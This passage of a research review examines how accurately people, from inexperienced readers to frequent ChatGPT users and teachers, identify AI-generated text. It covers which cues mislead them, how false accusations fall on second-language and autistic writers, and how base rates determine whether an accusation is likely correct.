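Russell and colleagues hired freelancers online to judge the batches of 60 articles. For each article, the judges gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons in a paragraph. A batch took six to eight hours, so they probably put in much more effort than the crowd workers in earlier studies.

GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four judges who had never used a language model, or did not use one for writing, recognised 56.7% of them but also called 52.5% of the human articles machine generated. That is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4.0. The five frequent users recognised 92.7% of the machine articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4.4. These false positive rates come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives 51.7% and 4.0%, but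 the frequent users' individual results average 3.3%, which matches the text.

Only the frequent users judged the other four batches, each with new articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine articles for one batch, and GPT-4o wrote those for another, then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The last two batches used o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the final batch, the researchers also built a humanizer, a tool or prompt meant to make machine-generated text pass as human. They paid each judge $45 to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would take for human.

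Each cell below gives the number of machine articles caught, then the number of human articles mislabelled, each out of 30.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro with humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 29, 1 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 29, 2 | 27, 7 |
| User 2 | 29, 0 | 24, 9 | 26, 3 | 27, 3 | 26, 3 |
| User 3 | 26, 2 | 30, 0 | 28, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| User 4 | 27, 2 | 29, 4 | 30, 3 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
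| User 5 | 28, 0 | 28, 2 | 28, 0 | 28, 0 | 28, 0 |
| Majority vote | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 29, 0 | 30, 0 |

Only User 5 was steady throughout. User 3, the judge misled by contractions and slang, caught 93.3% of the paraphrased articles but only 16.7% of those from o1-Pro and none of the humanized ones. User 2, who relied heavily on words that models overuse, mislabelled 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. User 2 had no experience with Claude, which overuses different words from ChatGPT. Three other judges had not used Claude either, yet each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. User 1 mislabelled 23.3% of the human articles in the last batch.

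### How the researchers chose the five

The first five recruits had varied backgrounds, and only one, a freelance editor who used language models daily, did well. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten similar freelancers, who had a background in writing or editing, often used language models, and had edited machine-generated text. Each first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original recruits had judged correctly. Five of the freelancers got at least four right and went on to judge the whole first batch. Four of those reached the required score of 54 out of 60 and joined the editor for the remaining experiments.

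The 92.7% and 3.3% therefore come from the same batch that the researchers used to select the judges. Nobody who scored below 90% could be in the group, so its average had to be high. When people are picked for a high score, part of that score is usually luck, which will not carry over to the next test. User 3 entered the group with exactly 54 correct answers.

The later batches do not have this problem, because the researchers had already chosen the judges, so they give a better estimate of the judges' skill. On those 240 articles, the five caught 85.5% of the machine texts and mislabelled 6.2% of the human ones, almost twice the false positive rate in the first batch. Their d′ was still about 2.6, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary readers tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues, so the skill was real.

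Selection also limits what the study can show about frequent users as a group. The title refers to people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks, but only four of the ten new recruits with that background qualified. The other six may not have been bad judges, since five of them failed a test of only five unusually hard articles. Poor judges could also pass such a short test, since someone guessing at random would do so about 19% of the time.

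Neither frequent use of language models nor writing experience was enough on its own to make someone a good judge. Of the four judges who performed near chance, one used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Two others, a professional writer and a copywriter, had little or no experience with language models. The five who did well mostly had both kinds of experience. This fits the idea that people learn to recognise machine prose by correcting it, but a comparison of nine people cannot establish that.

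### Why a vote does better than its members

The majority verdict, shared by at least three of the five judges, correctly identified 149 of the 150 machine articles and mislabelled none of the 150 human ones. Individually, the judges made 42 false accusations, but never three against the same article. The true rate of false accusations may still be above zero, since a panel that wrongly accused 2% of such writers would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 150 articles.

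Voting helps if the judges are better than chance and make their mistakes on different texts. If five judges each mislabelled 6.2% of human texts, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would mislabel only about 0.2%. If each judge instead had the inexperienced readers' 52.5% false positive rate, the majority would mislabel about 55% of human texts.

The five frequent users looked for different things, such as invented names, overused words or unnatural quotations, so they probably tended to make mistakes on different texts. The vote failed when several judges relied on the same evidence. It missed one o1-Pro article because the three judges who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too little evidence there to call it machine generated.

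One weak member can also leave a panel with little room for error. In the last batch, User 3 called every machine article human, so the vote on each of those articles was right only if at most one of the other four members missed it. Those four missed nine articles between them, all different. If their misses had fallen on articles at random, this would have happened only about 37% of the time, so the panel's perfect score in that batch was partly luck.

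The judges also worked separately. Lecturers who discuss an essay before voting, or who know that a colleague already suspects it, may all repeat one person's mistake.

### What kinds of text the results cover

All 300 articles were English nonfiction of fewer than 1,000 words. Professional writers and editors produced the human ones for eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest*. The false positive rates apply to polished journalism and may not hold for a student's essay, a novel or a scientific paper by someone writing in a second language. Russell and colleagues also ran a pilot with stories from Reddit, in which inexperienced judges caught 62.5% of the machine stories. This was somewhat more than with articles, partly because Reddit users write in capitals and abbreviations that the model was not told to imitate.

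Russell and colleagues also did not deliberately include mixed text. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* describes a test in which human raters judged texts written by people, lightly or heavily edited by a model, or generated by a model from bullet points or from scratch. The raters were right 19% of the time. Of the 30 texts written entirely by people, they called 5 human, 12 mixed and 13 machine generated. Of the 30 generated from scratch, they called only 3 machine generated, 17 mixed and 10 human. Frequent users might do better on such texts, but Russell and colleagues did not test that.

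### Researchers judging their own languages

The 87.6% average in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* covers 16 collections of texts in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Kazakh. The texts included news, student essays, tweets and Wikipedia articles. The researchers deliberately left out ordinary readers. All 19 judges were advanced students or postdoctoral researchers who worked on language technology, and all judged texts in their native language. The six undergraduates among them had spent one or two years studying the detection of machine-generated text.

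This expertise partly explains why the result is so much higher than the near-chance results of most other studies, but the task was also easier. In 17 of the 21 tests, the judges saw a human text and a machine text together and had to say which was which. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Only two tests used single texts, and accuracy was 50.1% for Arabic tweets and 80.0% for Russian academic summaries. Pairing does not explain all of the high accuracy, because three judges were right 97% of the time in a test with Chinese student essays where both texts in a pair could be human or both machine generated.

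Some of the accuracy may also reflect how the researchers gathered the texts. Machine texts often had bullet points and symbols marking headings or bold type, while the human texts were mostly plain blocks, possibly because they lost their formatting during collection. A student who pastes a model's answer into an essay would probably remove such marks.

In 16 of the 21 tests a single person did all the judging, so an average for one language may reflect one researcher's ability. Five specialists each scored 99 or 100% on answers from a Chinese question site, while the Vietnamese judge scored 50.7% on pairs of Wikipedia articles, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it.

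The prompts were also simple at first. When the judges described the differences they had noticed and wrote new prompts to remove them, their average accuracy fell to 72.5% on 13 of the collections. That corresponds to about 66% on single texts, close to the 64% that university teachers reached in *DEDICAITE*. This rough comparison suggests that much of the specialists' advantage depended on nobody having tried to hide the usual signs of machine writing.

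Outside the laboratory, people often don't try to disguise machine-generated text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters were good at spotting survey answers that respondents had taken from a language model. The researchers attribute this mainly to respondents who didn't disguise the answers, and they expect the advantage to be temporary.

### Does everyday use of a model help?

Frequent use of AI may not be enough to make ordinary readers good judges. Milička and colleagues asked their Czech participants how often they worked with AI, on an eight-point scale from never to every day, and the answers did not predict accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because working with AI may mean looking up facts or writing code, neither of which requires close attention to a model's prose. The Czech passages were also much shorter than Russell and colleagues'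 articles, which averaged between 600 and 800 words, so experienced readers had much less text to judge.

Other evidence weakly suggests that experience helps. Zaitsu and colleagues cite a study by Silva and colleagues in which editorial board members who had used language models before were more accurate. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, may also matter. Chein and colleagues attribute part of the difference between readers to it in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* Someone who wants to rely on a particular reader's judgment still needs to know how that reader does on texts of known origin.

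### Learning from feedback

Russell and colleagues never told their judges which answers were right, so the frequent users had developed their skill before the study. Milička and colleagues tested whether people could learn the skill in a single session. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and had each person judge 17 pairs of passages. One group saw after every answer which passage was human, and the other saw its results only at the end. Neither group received advice on what to look for.

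The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. The true averages probably lie between 62 and 68% and between 52 and 59% respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. Scores varied widely from pair to pair, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half of the session. The gain is still modest, because 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts.

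Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Without feedback, confident answers were more likely to be wrong, and several people stuck to a mistaken strategy and got nearly every answer wrong. With feedback, people were right more often when they were confident than when they were hesitant, and nobody was consistently wrong. Feedback apparently led participants to give up false beliefs about machine writing, such as that it is always stiff and formal. A teacher about to accuse a student may benefit more from learning when to distrust a strong impression than from a few extra points of accuracy.

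Earlier training was less successful. Milička and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which feedback did not improve people's judgments of job applications or of dating and Airbnb profiles. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, crowd workers received written advice, labelled examples with explanations, or a labelled pair to compare. According to Milička and colleagues, only the labelled examples clearly helped, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* puts accuracy after training at about 55%. The instructions in *DEDICAITE* also made little difference overall. People seem to learn more from practice with texts of known origin than from descriptions of machine style, but the studies differ too much to be sure.

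Milička and colleagues did not test their participants again after the session, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts. All the machine passages were GPT-4o's responses to a single prompt, so participants may have learned how that model continues a Czech text without learning anything that would help them with another model. Most participants were students or recent graduates, with an average age of 24.

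### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Russell and colleagues with the models of 2026. The multilingual study appeared at a major conference in July 2026, but its machine texts came from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The o1-Pro batches are therefore still the best evidence on whether the skill carries over to new models. The judges had never seen text from such a model, and four of the five caught at least 27 of the 30 articles it wrote without instructions to evade detection. However, their average confidence fell from about 4.4 in the earlier batches to 4.2, and with the humanizer 15% of the verdicts received the lowest possible confidence rating.

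Text from newer models still contains evidence of its origin. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the strongest language models can now recognise machine-generated text about as well as the best detectors, whereas the models that Russell and colleagues tried as detectors did worse than their human panel. People may not be able to see the same evidence, however.

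The little research on people and recent models concerns edited text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants judged posts altered by models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside posts that people had written unaided. They recognised 43.0% of the altered posts and called about 22% of the human ones AI-altered, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 if "don't know" is treated as not calling a post AI-altered. Ordinary readers judging fully generated text in earlier studies scored roughly the same. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make the posts harder to spot. Participants recognised 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the model had simply refined the original. In the multilingual study, however, prompts that listed specific faults lowered accuracy, so a vague request may do little to help someone avoid suspicion.

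Researchers would have to retest the same people as new models come out to find out whether the skill decays. A single good result may not last long, since User 3's accuracy fell sharply from one batch to the next with no warning that anything had changed.

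## What leads readers to mistake human writing for machine writing?

Readers who wrongly call a text machine generated can usually give a reason, and different readers often give the same one. Experiments have shown that many of these reasons are false, and that a detector's score can sway readers who see it before the text. There is less evidence about which writers are most affected. Researchers have tested whether a writer's apparent gender, race or nationality affects how readily readers suspect machine writing. For autistic and formally trained writers, there are only reported cases and conjecture about how human readers respond.

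### Shared but mistaken cues

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants, using models that predate ChatGPT. Participants read self-presentations, the short personal descriptions that people post on professional, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and others from language models trained to write them. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 50 to 52% of the time, even when they were paid for correct answers, and no demographic group did better than the others.

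Participants still agreed with one another slightly more often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Even this weak agreement implies that the share of readers answering "machine" typically varied by about 13 percentage points from one profile to the next. For roughly one profile in ten, two thirds or more of readers would answer "machine" whether or not that was correct, so a majority vote would not remove the mistakes they share.

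To identify the shared cues, Jakesch and colleagues had 1,300 other crowd workers mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to measure other features. They then compared the features that led readers to judge a profile machine-generated with those that machine-generated profiles had.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it machine generated | Odds that it was machine generated |
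|---|---|---|
| Seems nonsensical | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repeats itself | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Has grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Uses long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| Uses the first person or mentions family | Lower | No clear difference |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of machine writing. A simple rule based only on crowd workers' labels for these two faults was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. The readers' other beliefs cancelled out most of this advantage. Some took bad grammar as a sign of a poor machine, and others as a sign of a fallible person. On balance, grammatical problems made them suspect a machine, although the crowd workers had found such problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and only 14.8% of the machine ones.

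The researchers also showed that a program could exploit these beliefs. They trained classifiers to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used them to select from newly generated ones. Participants rated 65.7% of the selected profiles as human (71% for professional profiles), compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% of those by real people. The researchers had only filtered the language model's output, not improved the model. Profiles by real people fail the same filter if they describe work in long words and never mention family.

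These figures are out of date. Current models rarely write nonsense, so one of the few cues that worked in 2022 is now of little use.

### What inexperienced readers and frequent users look for

In the explanations that Russell and colleagues collected, inexperienced judges relied on different cues from frequent users of language models. The inexperienced judges took any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of a machine. They expected people to write grammatically and machines to make mistakes, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to machines, and so misjudged many human articles, because journalists are often expected to write neutrally.

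Frequent users relied on narrower signs. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. They looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", rather than rare words in general. They also noticed formulas such as "not only ... but also", lists of exactly three items and vaguely optimistic endings. Some signs pointed to a human author, such as repeating "says" after quotations, as journalists do, while models tend to vary it with "notes" or "explains".

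These cues sometimes misled the frequent users too. When they mistook human writing for machine writing, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". They mentioned it in more than half of their explanations overall, so it was not an especially common reason for their mistakes.

Vocabulary clues could mislead other readers more than they misled the frequent users. The guidebook of the frequent users' clues lists more than 100 suspicious words. Some are fairly unusual, such as "tapestry" and "whimsy", but the list also includes "health", "role", "support" and "key", and even the phrase "such as". Hardly anyone could write a magazine article without using several of these. The frequent users presumably paid attention to how often such words appeared and how the writer used them, but a teacher would not learn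 this from the list.

Czech readers had misconceptions similar to those of the inexperienced Americans. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Milička and colleagues, reports that participants expected machine text to resemble administrative or scientific prose and human text to resemble dialogue or storytelling. They also wrongly believed that the more readable of two texts was usually the human one. These expectations sometimes helped, but often failed when a person had written something formal.

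### Writing that seems out of place

Different readers can distrust opposite qualities. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont, over 90% of whom felt they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written a text. Some said that machine text was flowery, with long sentences, and others that it was plain, with short ones. Some pointed to errors and others to their absence, so almost any text would match somebody's description. One student described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors.

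Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 11,882 cases in which English Wikipedia editors had marked an article as AI-generated, about half of them with a stated reason. The students most consistently associated AI with neutrality and a lack of opinion or emotion, while the editors most consistently associated it with opposite traits, such as enthusiasm, promotional language and exaggerated claims of importance.

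The researchers attribute this contradiction to differences in what each setting requires. Students expect a friend to have opinions, whereas Wikipedia requires its editors to be neutral, and in both places readers became suspicious of writing that did not fit. The researchers call this mismatch pragmatic infelicity. Many of the readers' reasons contain words such as "too" or "overly", which suggests that they objected to an excess of some quality rather than to the quality itself. This would also explain why teachers suspect learners' essays when the English is good, and why journal reviewers suspect their peers' abstracts when the writing is weak.

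Similar groups of professionals can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists correctly judged whether abstracts were machine generated 49.3% of the time, and they did better on the human abstracts than on the machine ones. A nearly identical study by Hack and colleagues tested ear, nose and throat specialists, who were right 44.7% of the time but more often mistook human abstracts for machine-generated ones.

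Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the accusations were correct, and many of the Wikipedia tags may have been. They also relied on the reasons people gave, which may not be the real ones. But the idea that readers react to a mismatch fits the experiments, and it suggests that people risk being mistaken for machines when they write in a way their readers do not expect from them.

An accusation of machine writing may be a way to dismiss an opinion rather than a claim about who wrote the text. The survey included a short conversation about whether it is ever acceptable to end a relationship by no longer replying. One person said never, the other said it depended, and the first replied, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this reply as a dismissal of the other person's opinion.

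### Markers that expire

Even an accurate cue can stop working, and the em dash has reversed its meaning for some readers. In the study by Russell and colleagues, frequent users judged articles by models from 2024 and thought that machine text avoided dashes. One took a mix of dashes and brackets as evidence of a human author. By the summer of 2026, the em dash was one of the few signs of AI on which the Vermont students largely agreed. In BusinessWorld's *Too many em dashes?*, the psychologist Roger Kreuz describes a study in which many participants named the em dash as a sign of a chatbot, although their accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

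Kreuz also notes that words such as "delves" and "crucial" have become much more common in scientific articles over the past few years, which implies that some researchers use models to write or edit. This trend is much weaker evidence about any one article than about the articles as a whole, where it is good evidence, because scientists also used these words before chatbots existed, and researchers who now often read them may pick them up without ever using ChatGPT.

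Constructions such as "not only X but Y" can mislead readers in the same way. Both the frequent users and the Vermont students named this one as a sign of machine writing, and models do seem to overuse it. But it is also an ordinary rhetorical device that models learned from people.

A marker can also lose value because people find out about it. When Russell and colleagues instructed o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs, the frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 42.3% of their correct explanations, down from 57.1%. They noticed other signs instead, such as the model now giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. Anyone who wants to hide that they used a model can remove the words that newspapers have warned about. Honest writers have no reason to do so, and over time they may make up a growing share of the people who still use those words.

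Wikipedia editors keep adding to their list of markers of AI writing. The researchers sorted the editors' reasons for tagging articles into 467 types, 212 of which appeared only once, and new types were still appearing in September 2026. Editors record common signs on a page called "Signs of AI writing", which other editors cite when they tag an article. Reasons that cited the page used a narrower vocabulary than the others. The reasons also became shorter. In December 2025, about 80% of them named a feature of the text, but by September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and most pointed instead to a page such as the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI articles. Three editors placed about 70% of all the tags, so the figures largely reflect the habits of a few people, but the wider community later adopted the same practice. A bare link gives an author much less to respond to than a complaint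 about a particular sentence.

Even a marker that is still current describes groups of texts better than it describes one author. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of machine-generated essays and 2% of human ones. Researchers comparing thousands of essays would rightly call it a marker, because it is ten times as common in machine writing. Yet in a school of 500 students who all do their own work, about ten would use it in any one assignment. If the phrase is a habit, they will be largely the same ten each time, because the 2% rate averages a few people who use the phrase constantly with many who never do. A teacher who trusts the marker will then suspect those students all year.

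Several markers of machine writing in one text may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they can share a cause. Someone who learned to write formally may use "moreover", em dashes, balanced sentences and tidy conclusions because of the same training, so a reader who treats these as four independent signs overestimates the evidence.

### Does it matter who the writer seems to be?

Readers may also suspect some people of using AI more than others, even when the text is the same. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested this in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, using press releases of 300 to 400 words, all written by people but presented as the work of fictional freelancers. Only a name and photograph indicated each freelancer's group. The researchers edited half of the press releases to sound more like AI by adding wordy phrases and replacing common words with rarer ones, such as "friendly"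 with "affable". Each participant rated four freelancers, one for each combination of group and writing style.

| Experiment | Participants | Press releases suspected | Press releases suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2% | Women 35.3% |
| Race | 334 | White men 40.2% | Black men 37.2% |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian names 42.0% | White American names 35.1% |

Participants suspected men more often than women, but only when the text had the wordier style. The difference between White and Black freelancers could easily be due to chance. The difference by nationality was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that also included writing style. Style cannot explain that difference, since each participant saw both styles with both kinds of names. The experiment may have been too small to show whether nationality affected suspicion.

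The wordier style had a more consistent effect than any of these identities, and it clearly raised suspicion in the experiments on race and nationality. This is direct evidence that unusual words and elaborate phrasing can lead readers to mistake human writing for machine writing.

Participants also said they would be much less likely to hire a freelancer they suspected of using AI. For every group of freelancers, their ratings fell from 70–80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI to about 40 when they strongly suspected it. Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, because a press release that a reader dislikes may seem both machine generated and badly written. The researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, so the suspicion rates of 35 to 42% are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading.

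According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), 10% of American teenagers surveyed in 2023 said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino ones. These are the students' own accounts, and the accusations may have been based on detectors as well as on teachers' judgment. Kadoma and colleagues tested adults judging strangers' press releases, so their result does not rule out bias in schools.

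### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that second-language writers face false accusations comes from tests of software, not human readers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese test takers. On average, the detectors classified 61.22% of the essays as machine generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. On 88 essays by American eighth graders, the average false positive rate was about 5%.

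The researchers attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. Simple, common wording is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity, as machine-generated text usually does. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. But the two groups of writers also differed in age, country and assignment, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

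Later tests have found that the bias depends on the detector and the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested three types of detectors on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Czech has complicated word endings, and learners made many grammatical errors, which made their texts harder for a model to predict. The simplest detector flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of native schoolchildren's, a difference that could be due to chance. It also flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so an unfamiliar genre caused far more false positives than a writer's native language did.

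Detectors for English text still vary widely. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged learners' essays more often. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. One detector had a false positive rate of 0.0%, and another had a rate of 100%. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Park and colleagues could not measure bias against second-language writers because they had no manuscripts by native speakers.

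Some commercial detectors make far fewer such errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and both had low false positive rates. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less certain verdicts were also counted. Detectors may also treat groups unequally by missing machine text. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four openly available detectors on more than 200,000 texts and found that they often failed to recognise machine text in the style of underrepresented groups.

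Human readers may make the opposite mistake from the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. Those detectors were more likely to flag writing with a limited vocabulary, but the experienced teachers tested by Fleckenstein and colleagues were more suspicious of learners' good essays than of their weak ones. Simple English with mistakes seems to reassure teachers that a person wrote it, so learners may be at greater risk of false suspicion once they write well or have someone correct their work. None of these experiments tested this directly by asking readers to judge comparable essays by native and second-language writers without knowing which was which.

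### Autistic and formally trained writers

Autistic people have described many false accusations of using AI. Chambers and Kelley cite a university professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had misled her professor. Two researchers who wrote about their own neurodivergence heard from a number of students and writers with similar experiences. These accounts are plausible, because diagnostic guides describe autistic language as formal, repetitive or pedantic, and readers often take such qualities as signs of a machine. But the accounts can't show whether readers suspect autistic writers more often than other writers.

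In their own experiment, Chambers and Kelley ran a software detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap was statistically significant but small, and posting in an autism forum is only a rough indication that someone is autistic. The posts from the autism forums were also no more predictable than the others, so the explanation Liang and colleagues gave for second-language essays does not seem to apply. An old detector's errors on Reddit posts are weak evidence of how a teacher would read an autistic student's essay.

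The idea that readers are especially likely to mistake formally trained writers' work for machine writing is only a conjecture. Kreuz suggests that people associate em dashes with chatbots because mainly experienced writers use them, and prose that contains them may seem too good to be human. Experiments by Kadoma and colleagues provide some indirect support, since rare words and elaborate phrasing raised suspicion, but they did not compare writers with different training.

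Fear of suspicion already affects how some people write. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student whose school laptop came with a detector that rated an essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story as 18% AI-written. The score fell to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without". The article also reports that some strong writers now tone down their style. This is again a reported case about software, but a student who avoids good words to satisfy a detector may also get a lower grade from a teacher.

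### Confidence without accuracy

People rarely accuse anyone when they feel unsure, so accusations tend to come from confident readers. But inexperienced readers often feel sure of judgments that are no better than guesses, as Fleckenstein and colleagues found when they tested trainee teachers.

People rarely get feedback that would correct this. Someone who believes ChatGPT wrote a restaurant review almost never finds out who did. A teacher who accuses a student may get a confession, which seems to confirm her skill, or a denial, which she may put down to dishonesty. She will seldom hear about the machine-generated essays she accepted, so her confidence can grow with every case whether or not she judges well. In the Czech experiment, feedback made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, but such feedback requires texts whose origin someone knows for certain.

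### Seeing a detector's score first

Many teachers see a detector's report before they read the paper. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested how this affects 214 university teachers, almost none of whom had used a detector. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector, which gave the share of AI content as either 7% or 87%. They then all read the same Chinese course paper on online education, which the researchers had written to be of medium quality. For half of each group, the report also highlighted four sentences in red, with advice to look at them more closely. These sentences were conventional but had no obvious errors.

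| Detector report | Belief that AI was involved (1 to 7) | Grade (0 to 100) | Readiness to intervene (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 2.23 | 73.30 | 3.40 |
| 7%, highlighting | 2.92 | 71.87 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 5.93 | 60.64 | 4.89 |
| 87%, highlighting | 6.35 | 51.61 | 5.66 |

Teachers graded the same paper almost 13 points lower when it had the high score, and highlighting lowered the grade by another 9 points. When the score was low, highlighting made no clear difference. Teachers' readiness to intervene was measured by whether they would demand a revision, remind the student of the rules on AI, or ask how the student had written the paper.

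Trusting a detector can be reasonable, since some are more accurate than most readers, but the teachers didn't know this one's error rate. They also rated the paper's logical structure lower when the score was high, although the structure didn't depend on who had written it. The score apparently changed how they read the paper as well as what they believed about its author. Highlighting lowered their ratings of language more than their ratings of originality or structure, which fits the idea that ordinary phrases look suspicious once a report has marked them.

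The effect in real grading is probably smaller. The contrast between 7% and 87% was extreme, and Du and colleagues used only one paper. Every teacher saw a report, so it is unclear how much the high score raised suspicion and how much the low one reduced it. Some participants may have repeated the report's number when asked how likely AI involvement was.

Another experiment suggests that teachers also defer to machines on other questions. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes a test in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong grade, attributed to either an AI system or another teacher. When the grade was too harsh, the resulting unfairness was 22% larger with the AI label. In both experiments, teachers saw the machine's verdict before the work or alongside it, so it remains to be tested whether they would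 resist it better if they first read the paper and wrote down their own.

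## How likely is an accusation to be correct?

A reader's false positive rate is the chance that she will accuse an honest writer. Anyone acting on an accusation needs to know instead the chance that the accused writer used a language model. Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023) made this point about OpenAI's detector. OpenAI had published the detector's true and false positive rates, but neither rate measured what share of the flagged homework a machine had written.

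Bayes' rule gets from the error rates to that share. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. If 10% of the texts in a pool are machine generated, the odds that a random one is machine generated are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a verdict is if the text is machine generated than if a person wrote it. For the verdict "machine generated", it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds that the text is machine generated given the verdict.

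### Single readers

In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers labelled 56.7% of the machine articles and 52.5% of the human ones as machine generated, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If 10% of texts are machine generated, an accusation from these readers raises the probability that a text is machine generated to just under 11%. The frequent users had rates of 92.7% and 3.3% on the same articles, a ratio of about 28. Their accusation raises the odds from 1:9 to 28:9, a probability of about 76%.

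In a pool of 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine generated, a frequent user would flag about 93 machine texts and 30 human ones, so about 76% of her accusations would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were machine generated, she would flag about 9 of them and 33 human texts, and only about 22% of her accusations would be correct.

On the later batches, a fairer test of their skill, the frequent users caught 85.5% and mislabelled 6.2%, a ratio of about 14.

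Few other readers are nearly as accurate. The clinicians in *Confidence without consensus?* recognised 49.3% of machine-generated abstracts and mislabelled 37.6% of human ones. One reader did much better in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), correctly classifying 108 of 120 introductions to research articles, half of them written by Claude. This reader mislabelled six human and six machine introductions. However, the reader had first seen a summary of how the two kinds tended to differ in that collection.

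| Who makes the accusation | Likelihood ratio | Correct if base rate is 1% | Correct if base rate is 10% | Correct if base rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1% | 11% | 52% |
| Clinicians (*Confidence without consensus?*) | 1.3 | 1% | 13% | 57% |
| University teachers (*DEDICAITE*) | 2.1 | 2% | 19% | 67% |
| One briefed reader of introductions | 9 | 8% | 50% | 90% |
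| Frequent users, later batches | 14 | 12% | 61% | 93% |
| Frequent users, first batch | 28 | 22% | 76% | 97% |

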